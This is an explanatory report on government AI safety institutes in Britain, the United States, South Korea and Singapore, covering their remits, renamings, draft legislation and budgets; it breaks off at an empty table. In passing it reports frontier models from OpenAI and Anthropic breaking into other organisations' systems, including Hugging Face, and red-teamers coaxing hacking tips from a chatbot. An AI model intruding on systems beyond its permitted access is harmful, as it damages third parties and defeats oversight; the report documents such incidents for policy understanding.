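# Government AI safety institutes: their remits, their money and the growth of their testing programmes

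## What these institutes are and how they began

An AI safety institute is a government body that mainly tests the most advanced AI models and studies their risks. Britain opened the first one in November 2023, the United States announced its own at about the same time, and Japan, Canada, France, South Korea and Singapore followed. Their researchers mostly work by agreement with developers, who let them examine new models, often before public release. The researchers then report on what each model can do and how easily someone could misuse it.

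The British and American institutes cannot order a company to hand over a model or stop it from releasing one. Both have changed their names since 2023 and dropped the word "safety". The British body is now the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The American one is part of NIST, the federal standards agency, and is on its third name. It is easiest to call it CAISI, the initials of its second name, under which it published evaluations of several Chinese models.

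### Why governments wanted their own testers

Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became chair of the UK government's new AI taskforce in June 2023. The science department had only one AI researcher at the time, he recalled about a year later in the AI Safety Institute's fourth progress report. Most of the people who understood the newest models worked for the companies that sold them. By the time of the report, Hogarth had more than 30 technical researchers.

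The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper of the British body, said that few private organisations were evaluating the most advanced systems, that most of this testing took place inside the leading AI companies, and that nobody outside could verify the results. An official who wanted to know whether a new model could help someone make a chemical weapon had, in effect, to take the developer's word for it. The first progress report from Hogarth's team, the UK government's *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023), had already warned that without a neutral third party to develop the tests, AI companies would be "marking their own homework". Ministers repeated the phrase at the institute's launch.

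The founding paper also argues that the neutral party should be the state, because companies' own tests followed no common standard of quality and a public body would be free of commercial pressure. A university or a well-run private auditor could also meet those two needs. National security provides a stronger reason for a government laboratory. To judge whether a model's advice on a weapon is useful, a tester has to know what useful advice would look like, and governments keep much of that knowledge secret. The UK government concluded that only governments could run such tests.

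Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary, called the release of ChatGPT a "Sputnik moment" and gave the institute the mission of minimising surprise from rapid advances in AI. Officials expected to write rules for the technology eventually and wanted to understand it first. The same paper acknowledges that evaluations might not find the limits of a model's abilities or show that its protections work, so the institute would never declare a system "safe".

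### From taskforce to institute

The British institute grew out of a body with a broader purpose. In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's government announced start-up money for a Foundation Model Taskforce (*Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*). Foundation models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are AI systems trained on massive datasets. The taskforce was to help Britain build and adopt the technology as well as make it safe. Sunak promised it "authority and agility" (*Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*), and the team under Hogarth, its leader, began describing itself as a start-up inside government. Ministers told Parliament that they had renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce on 7 September.

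Two months later Britain hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre. On the summit's closing day, 2 November, Sunak turned the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute. The institute took over only the taskforce's safety work. The science department kept the other jobs, finding uses for AI in public services and strengthening the country's own AI capability, as ordinary policy work.

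The American AI Safety Institute may have taken shape later than the British one, but it had a name and a British partner on the day the British one opened. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* lists a partnership with the American institute, and in the same announcement Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, promised that the two would work "in lockstep". The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that keeps a directory of AI policies, slightly oversimplifies this order of events in *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), which describes the British body as the model for later institutes in the United States, Japan, Canada, France, South Korea and Singapore.

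The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind sent warm statements for the launch, as did senior people at Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. The German government was less enthusiastic, saying it was "interestedly taking notice". Statements of welcome are easy for companies to make, and the institute's access to their models was less settled than the statements suggest. Leading developers had pledged to give the taskforce priority access to their systems, but the founding paper says only that the government "will seek" the same for its successor. The institute therefore opened with money, a research team and priority on a national supercomputer, but still depended on the companies' goodwill for models to test.

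### The basic terms

A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time, so a model that qualified in 2023 doesn't qualify now. The UK government acknowledged that people disagree about the term, and it gave its institute a slightly wider scope that includes systems built for one task if they could do a lot of harm.

An *evaluation* is a structured test of a model. Testers may want to know what the model can do, such as whether it can help with a cyberattack, or what it tends to do, such as whether it deceives the people who operate it. They may also test its *safeguards*, which are the training, filters and account checks that stop it from helping with harmful requests. Researchers test safeguards by trying to break through them, either by hand or with automated tools, and sometimes examine one protective component alone. Under the British definition, an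 evaluation is not a pass-or-fail test and sets no conditions for release.

A *pre-deployment evaluation* takes place before a company releases a model to the public, when the company can still strengthen a filter or delay the launch. Institutes also test models after release. For example, NIST lists an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, from April 2026. That model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run it, so the testers needed nobody's permission. Outsiders can access an unreleased model only if its developer agrees, because it sits on the developer's computers.

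Hence the *voluntary access agreement*, an arrangement by which a company lets an institute test its models without any legal obligation to do so.

In November 2026, the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety* compared this work with the crash-testing of cars. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars into walls with dummies inside and measures what happens to the dummies. Government researchers analyse the data and share it with the public, and the agency sets national safety standards. The comparison illustrates well why a government might want to run its own tests, but it does not extend to the standards. A car maker must meet them, whereas an AI developer has no such standard to meet and can decide whether to hand over its model at all.

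The comparison with crash tests also fails in a smaller way. Engineers know what a crash is, but there is still no standard safety test for AI agents, which carry out long chains of steps without human prompting. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher about to join the University of California, Berkeley, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. Older tests check only whether the final booking is correct, so they can miss a serious mistake that the agent made on the way.

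### Four jobs, and the one that most institutes lack

Testing sets these institutes apart from other government offices with an interest in AI. They also do research, write standards and guidance, and advise their governments, in proportions that vary by country.

Britain's AI Security Institute leans towards research. It studies how reliably AI systems behave as people intend, and how people could keep control of a system that doesn't. It funds outside scientists with more than £15 million in grants and gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations. Officials set out the reasoning in 2023, when they wrote that measuring a danger does not remove it, and that the institute should take up promising work that companies and universities were neglecting.

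Setting standards is a more natural task for the American body because its parent, NIST, is a standards agency. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center's staff develop guidelines and best practices for the security of AI systems and help industry to write voluntary standards. They recently produced a set of key practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of models. UK AISI is starting to work on standards too. On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, announced in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* that the institute would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting.

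An unusually public example of advice came the same day. UK AISI's directors had written to Burnham about the pace of AI development, and at his request the institute published the text as de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. Burnham read its conclusion to a parliamentary committee. The Straits Times reported in *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* that the directors, while "highly uncertain", believed AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. Burnham used the warning to argue for an agreement among the G20 countries. American advice is usually less public and is given through joint work with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies. CAISI also has an agreement to support AI evaluation when the federal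 government buys AI systems.

NIST also gives its centre the tasks of serving as industry's main point of contact in the federal government for testing and joint research, and of representing American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. UK AISI's description of itself includes no equivalent of either task.

Most institutes are not regulators. A regulator applies binding rules, can demand information, and can punish a company that breaks the rules or keep a product off the market. The UK government said from the start that its institute "is not a regulator" and is not responsible for release decisions. The American remit explicitly makes both the standards and the agreements with developers voluntary. If testers at either body find that a model gives real help with a cyberattack, they can tell the company and warn the rest of government,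 and they may publish, but the company decides what to do. Even on the day he spoke of a dangerous tipping point, Burnham only asked developers to be transparent and offered them his institute's help with independent evaluation.

This arrangement has some merit, because companies have an obvious reason to be wary of showing an unreleased model to an office that could fine them for what it finds. British officials also hoped in 2023 that their institute could act as a trusted go-between for rival firms, since competition law and worries about intellectual property limit what those firms tell one another. The drawback is that findings matter only if somebody acts on them. Public pressure is one of the few ways a body without legal powers can influence companies, so it matters whether the institutes publish their findings. CAISI suddenly stopped publishing its safety reports in 2026, the Associated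 Press reported, and by August members of Congress were asking why.

### The main bodies in late 2026

The changes of name cause much confusion, even in official sources. Peter Kyle, who succeeded Donelan as technology secretary when Labour came to power in July 2024, announced the British change at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Kyle (2025) confirmed this in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, but the OECD's directory dates the change to January. Kyle wanted the name to reflect a focus on risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime.

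The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, as announced in the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. In autumn 2026 "Super Intelligence" replaced "AI" in the name, after President Trump issued an executive order to rename AI with his preferred term. *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) describes NASA officials hurrying to comply with the order. The centre's published list of tasks is almost word for word the 2025 list, with "SI" in place of "AI".

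| Country | Current name | Earlier names | Founded | Parent department | Main job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute (UK AISI) | Foundation Model Taskforce, Frontier AI Taskforce (both 2023); AI Safety Institute (2023–25) | 2023 | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Testing leading models before and after release; research on risks and remedies |
| United States | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | US AI Safety Institute (2023–25); Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2025–26) | Announced 2023 | Department of Commerce, through NIST | Testing for national-security risks by voluntary agreement; guidelines and voluntary standards |

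The American institute's budget is about an eighth of the British one's, according to the Associated Press. Of the countries that followed, Singapore was involved earliest. At the time of the Bletchley summit, its Infocomm Media Development Authority agreed to work with the British institute on tools for testing frontier models. The institutes' international network has also dropped "safety" from its name and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science.

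## How a remit is set, and how it is changed

An institute's remit is the work it is meant to do, and governments have set remits in three ways. A minister can set up a unit inside a department and tell its staff what to work on. In the United States, the president can sign an executive order or the head of a department can issue a directive. A legislature can also pass an act, which gives the institute a *statutory footing*, meaning that its existence and duties are set in law and no minister or president can end them alone.

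| Basis of the remit | Who can change it | How fast | Whom it obliges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minister's decision | The minister, the prime minister or their successors | Within a day | Officials in the department |
| Executive order or departmental directive | The president or the department head, or their successors | Within a day | Federal officials; companies only where an existing statute allows it |
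| Statute | The legislature | Usually months or years | Anyone the act names, including ministers and companies |

An executive order usually only instructs civil servants, but it can bind companies if a statute gives the president that power. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI required developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training plans and share the results of their own safety tests. He could do this because the Defense Production Act of 1950 already let presidents demand information from industry.

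### A unit inside a British department

UK AISI is a unit of the science department. Rishi Sunak created it by announcement, and no act of Parliament sets out its duties. The technology secretary can add or remove tasks without a vote in Parliament, and Peter Kyle did both when he renamed the institute in February 2025.

Kyle added a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office on problems such as the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. He also said the institute would not look into freedom of speech or decide what counts as bias. This narrowed the remit, because the founding paper of 2023 had included biased outputs among the harms to society that the institute would test for.

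Kyle said the work itself would not change, and for most of the testers he seems to have been right. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times feature from May 2026, describes members of the institute's red team (staff who play the attacker) trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. They had recently talked OpenAI's newest chatbot into giving hacking tips. The institute already covered weapons and cyberattacks in 2023. The change went against people who wanted a government laboratory to test AI systems for discrimination, and they had no bill to oppose.

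A loose remit has also helped the institute. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026), UK AISI appears to have more influence across government than its American counterpart. Its staff work with the National Cyber Security Centre and contribute to regulators' work. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. None of this required legislation, and a new prime minister could replace her as adviser immediately.

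The British remit came under more scrutiny in the second half of 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. On 23 October, *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) asked whether the institute was still fit for purpose. Taylor describes a body that keeps Britain in touch with the United States and China but has to act carefully as calls for regulation grow. Mint's September opinion column, *AI oversight*, is more admiring. It argues that Britain has already built the watchdog that American technology executives want, and notes that the institute has more funding than any other such agency.

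UK AISI still does its original job of warning ministers in time. Since the break-ins, some politicians have also wanted somebody to be able to stop a dangerous release. A technology secretary could not give the institute that power on their own authority, because compelling a company takes an act of Parliament.

Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, has moved towards such an act without committing to one. In August, according to ITPro's *Reports*, he told Reuters that he would consider rules to force testing before release if they were needed. By October he was promising to "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI policy, found only measures that ministers would consider, explore or look at in the October announcement. According to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, she found no new regulatory power, timetable or obligation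 on developers.

Labour promised a comprehensive AI bill under Keir Starmer. It had not appeared under Andy Burnham by September, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, although Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights was calling for one. The only bill on the most advanced systems came from a backbencher, Alex Sobel, who wants to ban superintelligent AI. It had no government support, and such bills rarely pass.

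### An American centre that Congress never created

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 required NIST to write guidelines for testing AI, and on 1 November the Commerce Department announced the American institute, which would do much of the work. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, ending the companies' duty to report their tests. The institute stayed open because the Commerce Department had set it up and had not reversed that decision. Congress has never formally authorised it, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

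Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, rewrote the remit in a press statement in June 2025. He complained that officials had used national security as cover for "censorship and regulations". In a list published by the US Department of Commerce, he told staff to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to examine foreign adversaries' AI systems for back doors and other hidden malicious behaviour. Much of the old remit remained in place. MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* reports that Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who leads the effort in Congress to establish CAISI in law, said at a hearing in January 2026 that the old and new bodies had "many of the same functions".

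Events moved faster in 2026, and the public knows much of the story only from people who would not give their names.

In April the White House forced out CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer and the Associated Press both report his removal, but the motive is less certain. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, with which the administration was feuding, and some officials thought he was removed because of that connection. The Wall Street Journal article that reports their view, which also appeared in Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, does not name the officials.

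In May CAISI announced that it would work with Google, Microsoft and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The announcement then disappeared from the Commerce Department's website without explanation. Only the Journal's unnamed sources say that White House officials ordered its removal. The agreements may well have survived, since Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026), published in August, still lists all three companies among those that CAISI works with.

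In June, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government put a new executive order into effect, people familiar with the matter told the Journal. In the reply that the newspaper printed, a White House spokeswoman praised Cairncross but did not address the instruction. The motive is again hearsay, but the Associated Press confirmed the halt, finding in November that the centre had still not resumed publication, long after a pause for paperwork might have ended. Testing continued inside the government, and NIST still publishes CAISI's security guidance.

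A government can also narrow an institute's remit in practice without editing its list of tasks, as happened to CAISI in the summer of 2026. The June order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA the job of building classified tests for advanced models (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Lutnick's list had put CAISI in charge of *unclassified* evaluations, so the two documents do not formally conflict. Even so, some officials complained to the Journal that a new group would be doing what CAISI already did. A White House memorandum on national security from the same month also left CAISI out of its section on AI threats.

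Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months, and the Commerce Department gave no reason. Arvind Raman, who runs NIST, became acting director in August and still held both jobs in November. Members of Congress asked about the missing assessments that month, but no law required CAISI to publish anything.

The autumn's change of name to CAISSI showed how easily a president can change the identity of a body that exists by directive. By the end of September, NIST's general page on AI, online since 2017, was titled *Super intelligence* (2017).

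### Closer to the White House

In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Reuters was repeating a story in The Information, which relied on one White House official and one senior Commerce official. Reuters could not immediately reach either institution for comment. The Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage CAISI about six months earlier, which would be around the time of Burns's dismissal.

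A month later two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. They also spoke anonymously, to protect people who still work there. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. The accounts differ on how formal the arrangement is, but they agree that the White House is involved, and CAISI probably now answers to it on at least some of its work.

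Critics fear political interference. An official who works close to the president may find it harder to report that a favoured company's model is dangerous, and the public might never learn that a finding had been softened. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research organisation, told the Associated Press that the administration treats model safety as a national security matter, decided in secret and at the executive's discretion, which sidelines privacy, consumer protection and civil rights.

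Others expect, with some reason, that the move will bring CAISI prominence and perhaps money. The centre had little say in the biggest American decisions about AI models in 2026. It seems to have tested one of two Anthropic models only days before the Commerce Department restricted exports of both in June, but Transformer concluded that the tests had little influence on the outcome, which depended on a struggle among people with access to the president. Those people might listen to technical staff who worked closer to them. The White House official quoted by The Information gave a similar reason for the move, saying that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring CAISI's leaders closer.

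The choice of supervisors makes the hopeful reading harder to support, because neither Cairncross nor Kratsios has an obvious reason to want more public test results. The Journal's sources connect Cairncross with the publication halt. Kratsios told Congress in January that CAISI should concentrate on standards because NIST does them well, and he did not give evaluation comparable weight in his answer.

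A testing body can have close ties to a country's leaders and still publish its findings, though. UK AISI's chief technology officer advises the prime minister, and the institute still released its findings on Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, six days after the company announced it. If the White House link is meant to give CAISI more influence, one would expect it to resume publishing assessments and its budget to grow, but by November the Associated Press had reported neither.

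The new chain of command is also as easy to undo as the old one. Trump has put a Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of coordinating federal work on AI. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force has no statutory authority either.

### What H.R. 9363 would write into law

Obernolte's main argument for a statute is continuity. He told the January hearing that it was unhealthy for every new administration to create a new agency, and that the government needed a body with a long-term mission. Kratsios agreed that Congress should write CAISI into law, but they disagree about what the law should require it to do.

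Obernolte introduced his bill with Democratic and Republican co-sponsors on 18 June 2026. A draft dated two days earlier, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), would give the commerce secretary 60 days to establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation inside NIST and three months to appoint a director.

Much of the director's job would be familiar to CAISI's present staff. The centre would set up a process for voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, test American and adversary systems, and help NIST to write voluntary standards. Three provisions would strengthen its position compared with the 2025 directive:

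- Evaluations under the agreements could be classified as well as unclassified, which closes the gap that the June order exposed.
- The White House would have to include the director in any process between agencies on AI policy.
- The director could send assessments straight to the National Security Council and the White House science office, without going through the commerce secretary.

The director would also have 180 days to publish a definition of the "covered frontier systems" that the act applies to. This would give CAISI some control over its own scope, and it could update the definition as models improve. The secretary could hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal civil service rules. Obernolte proposed in committee to lift that cap, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right number, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced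 by House Science* (2026).

The draft rules out any power for the centre to make or enforce regulations. To reassure companies, it would also bar federal, state and local governments from regulating an activity using information that a developer gave the centre about it. The centre could make such information public only with the developer's consent.

Under the draft, the commerce secretary "may" study the advantages and disadvantages of moving CAISI, either by making it a Commerce Department agency in its own right or by putting it inside another of the department's agencies. The study would also recommend to Congress what further authority and funding the centre should have. Because the study is optional, a secretary who preferred the present arrangement could choose not to do it.

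Some lawmakers have considered moving CAISI from the Commerce Department to the energy, defence or state departments, two people familiar with the House committee's discussions told Transformer. The Commerce Department exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with a testing body's interest in safety. The Energy Department has national-security laboratories and computing power. Transformer did not expect a move any time soon. The Great American AI Act, the wider package that Obernolte drafted with the Democrat Lori Trahan, would have taken CAISI out of NIST but kept it in the Commerce Department, and would have had it license private auditors.

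H.R. 9363 has not become law. The House Science Committee approved it by 29 votes to none on 25 June, working from a replacement text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363*, so details of the draft may have changed. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the package's bills had reached the House floor by 17 September, and that Obernolte hoped to combine them for a vote in December. In late November he still hoped to pass the package before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026).

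That date is a hard limit because bills that have not passed both chambers lapse when a Congress ends. Democrats will then control both chambers. They may well want a CAISI statute too, since every Democrat who voted in committee supported this bill, but they could write a different one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is already reworking the package's separate safety bill and may go ahead without Obernolte.

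### South Korea's act and Singapore's designation

South Korea has put its institute's remit into law, as Obernolte is attempting to do in the United States. Its AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024 inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state-funded research organisation. The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act a month later, and it came into force in January 2026. Article 12 describes the institute's work, which includes analysing risks, developing evaluation methods and cooperating with other countries.

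Under the Korean act, the science minister *may* operate such an institute. The act sets out the institute's work but does not require any minister to keep it open. The American bill is stricter on this one point, because it says that the secretary "shall" establish the centre. The Korean act also puts safety duties on developers of very large models, but the ministry is responsible for enforcing them.

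In 2024 Singapore's government designated an existing research centre, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, as the national AI safety institute. This makes the centre the country's official partner for foreign institutes, and the government could withdraw the designation as easily as it gave it. The centre's staff may have more academic freedom than civil servants, but they have no more power over companies.

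### How much a statute would protect

Transformer argued in July that a statute would help to insulate CAISI from political influence and would stop a hostile administration from abolishing it. The second claim is mostly right, because a president could not close the centre without Congress while the act was in force. But the draft of H.R. 9363 ends the act five years after it becomes law, so headlines about making CAISI permanent overstate what the bill does.

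The claim about political influence looks weaker if one considers what could have happened had the bill been in force in 2026. The White House could still have dismissed Burns, because the bill has the commerce secretary appoint the director and provides no fixed term or protection from dismissal. The May announcement could still have been taken down, because the bill requires a process for making agreements with companies but does not require anyone to announce them.

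The halt to publication is the most telling case. The draft bill makes publication compulsory for standards and guidelines, which nobody had tried to stop, but the director "may" publish an evaluation, as the director sees fit. A bold director could cite that clause if an official demanded silence, which is better than having no clause. But the director could lose the job for doing so, and Burns lasted four days in it.

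The statute would have made a difference on other points. It would have required officials to include the director in White House discussions between agencies, which might have given CAISI a voice in the June decisions. The president also could not have changed CAISI's name on his own, though the bill gives two names. Its text creates a Center for AI *Security* and Innovation, while the entry for the table of contents calls it the Center for AI *Standards* and Innovation.

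Members of Congress would also have had some information to start from in August, because the secretary would have to send them a yearly report on the centre's budget, its goals and new capabilities that could affect national security. The report would not have to include results for any particular model.

The bill places the centre in NIST, so formally moving it to the White House would take another act of Congress. But an informal request that staff keep a White House office informed would probably be lawful, and it would look quite normal because the director has a direct channel to the president's advisers.

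An act can authorise spending on the centre, but Congress has to provide the money separately. If it doesn't, the centre could exist in law with nobody to run the tests.

Congress could write more protection into the statute by giving the director a fixed term, or by requiring the centre to publish each assessment within a set number of months unless the contents are classified. But an administration may reasonably want to choose who handles intelligence about dangerous models, and companies that voluntarily lend their unreleased models might lend fewer if they knew that every weakness would be published. UK AISI publishes without any such requirement because British ministers have so far wanted it to, and a minister could end this with an instruction.

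H.R. 9363 leans towards the companies, because the centre would need a developer's consent to publish anything the developer had supplied. An American company could therefore keep much of an unfavourable assessment private even if the director wanted to publish it. The restriction would hardly affect open-weight Chinese models, because CAISI needs nothing from their developers to test them. The public record would probably contain much more detail about the weaknesses of Chinese models than about those of American ones.

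## How the money is decided and what it amounts to

CAISI's yearly appropriation stayed at $10 million from fiscal 2024 to fiscal 2026, although members of both parties in Congress and the president's science adviser want it to have more money. Britain's institute gets about eight times as much. The two governments set budgets very differently, which explains some of the gap.

### Britain: a settlement, then a top-up

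Every few years the Treasury agrees a budget with each department in a spending review. HM Treasury's *Spending Review 2025* (2025) set budgets for day-to-day spending up to 2028–29 and for capital investment up to 2029–30. Ministers at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) then divided the department's budget among the bodies it funds. Parliament approves the department's spending every year, but MPs do not vote separately on the institute's share.

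That share was £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. DSIT (2025) later published the official yearly figures. The institute had £66 million in 2025–26, the sum press reports tend to use, and was to have £60 million in each of the next four years.

Until the autumn of 2026, the plan was to cut the funding by 9% and then freeze it for three years. DSIT described this as enough "to maintain current operations", though inflation would make that harder in each of the four years. Other research bodies did better, including UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of British science, whose budget was to rise from £9.2 billion to almost £10 billion over the same period.

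A multi-year plan lets the institute's managers look further ahead than their American counterparts, but it does not guarantee the money. DSIT calls its figures a guide and reserves the right to move funds away from programmes that underspend or disappoint. A minister could therefore reduce the £60 million without a parliamentary vote on the institute.

The £100 million that Rishi Sunak's government announced for the original taskforce in 2023 was start-up money, not a yearly budget.

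The Treasury can also add money between spending reviews. After the 2025 settlement, for example, it gave DSIT an extra £141 million in capital funding for Eutelsat, a satellite company. In October 2026, the chancellor, John Healey, announced "an additional £120 million investment" in UK AISI for testing new systems and developing technical standards. HM Treasury published the announcement, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), a few days before the Budget of 28 October, and Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) confirms that the Budget included the sum.

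The Treasury gave no period for the £120 million, although it said a smaller item in the same package, £23 million for the AI Economics Institute, would be spent "over the next three years". UK AISI's yearly budget therefore remains unclear. If the department spreads the money over the three financial years from April 2027, the institute will have about £100 million a year. If it spends everything in two years, the institute will have £120 million a year and then drop back to £60 million. The institute would find it hard to pay testers on permanent contracts out of money that might stop in 2029.

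It is still a large increase, equal to half the total DSIT had planned to give the institute over four years. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links the package to the security incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models during testing. *Budget Bytes* (2026), by the technology trade association techUK, says that techUK had asked for more AISI funding in its submission to the Treasury, and calls the result "a welcome win".

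The new money for AI security, which techUK puts at more than £415 million, did not all go to the institute. The Budget gave £40 million to a separate National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents. Another £70 million will pay for a centre to find weaknesses in the country's computer systems.

### The United States: permission and money

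Congress normally funds an agency through two laws. An *authorisation* permits spending up to a certain sum, and an *appropriation* provides the money. In practice, Congress can appropriate money without an authorisation. Congress has never authorised CAISI, but its appropriators have funded it through NIST's budget.

The budget process is slow. NIST sends its request to the Commerce Department, which sends its own to the White House budget office. The president then submits a budget to Congress, where House and Senate committees write separate spending bills and have to reconcile them. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), presented on 16 June 2026, already included fiscal 2028, which begins more than 15 months after that date. AI security incidents can happen well before that year's money is available, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models,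 in July 2026.

For fiscal 2026, which ended on 30 September, Congress set aside at least $55 million for NIST's research on AI. Of this, "up to" $10 million was for CAISI, according to the official explanation of the spending law quoted by Federal Budget IQ. CAISI received the full $10 million, as FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports, and it had received the same amount in each of the two previous years.

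CAISI also has a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, spread over two years. Transformer's figure of about $15 million for 2026 includes the appropriation and half of the loan. The fund helps federal agencies replace old computer systems, and agencies usually have to repay it. MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal* (2026) reports that the fund's managers have prioritised full repayment since May 2025, although they may accept less for urgent cybersecurity and modernisation projects. If CAISI had to repay the whole loan from its own budget, and that budget stayed at $10 million, the repayments would equal a full year's appropriation.

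For fiscal 2027 the Trump administration asked Congress to raise CAISI's funding from $11.0 million to $28.0 million. The $11.0 million is NIST's figure, which is $1 million higher than the sum in the spending law. The increase would pay for testing commercial AI systems for cyber, chemical and biological threats, and for analysing the most advanced Chinese models.

The same request would have cut NIST's total budget to $854 million, from about $1.18 billion in 2026, excluding local projects chosen by members of Congress. The administration therefore wanted to make CAISI two and a half times as large within a much smaller agency, so the laboratories doing other work would have had to shrink. The House's version gives those laboratories $725.4 million in all, slightly less than even the administration requested. *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, a summary from Senate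 Appropriations Committee Republicans, lists $1.1 billion for NIST and no separate figure for CAISI.

Appropriators also have to work within a fixed total. According to the House Appropriations Committee's *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill*, the bill that funds NIST, the FBI and NASA is limited to $77.341 billion, $670 million less than in 2026. An extra $17 million is tiny beside that total, but it still has to come from another programme.

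By the end of November 2026, two months into fiscal 2027, there was still no final figure for the year. The House had passed three of the twelve spending bills and the Senate none, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline*. Agencies were running on a continuing resolution, a temporary funding law that was due to expire on 11 December. It held spending largely at the 2026 level, according to the law firm Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026). For CAISI that meant roughly $10 million a year, so the administration's proposed increase had not taken effect.

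Another temporary funding law looked likely. Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, quotes Senator Mike Rounds, a member of the appropriations committee, who expects one to last "until sometime in February or March". The White House has sent Congress a list of exceptions it wants in the next temporary law. CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* mentions a missile shield, NASA's Moon programme and the rules on hemp products, but not CAISI. If Congress passes a short extension, the Democratic majorities that take over in January will have much more influence on CAISI's budget, though they would still need some Republican votes in the Senate and the president's signature.

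### Why $100 million became $20 million

The larger American sums appear in bills that would authorise spending without providing the money. H.R. 9363 would authorise $20 million a year for CAISI, while the draft of Jay Obernolte's wider Great American AI Act included $100 million.

Obernolte would have preferred the larger sum in both. He told a House hearing in July that CAISI would probably need "closer to $100 million a year". Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, agreed that it could use more resources, mainly to recruit testers who would earn more in industry.

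According to Transformer, a House rule stopped Obernolte from securing more than $20 million for CAISI, because bills cannot allocate more to an agency than a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee. Two people familiar with the talks said the rule had stopped amendments for a larger sum before anyone formally introduced them. FedScoop instead reported that Obernolte offered an amendment for $100 million and withdrew it because nobody could yet know what CAISI would need. Both accounts could be true, since members of Congress often offer an amendment that cannot pass to put their support on record. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have voted for the $100 million amendment.

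The president's request for 2027 is $8 million higher than the $20 million in the bill meant to strengthen CAISI. Appropriators sometimes provide more than an earlier law authorised, but if the bill passed, its lower figure would give them an easy reason not to.

| Sum | What it is | Is the money available? |
|---|---|---|
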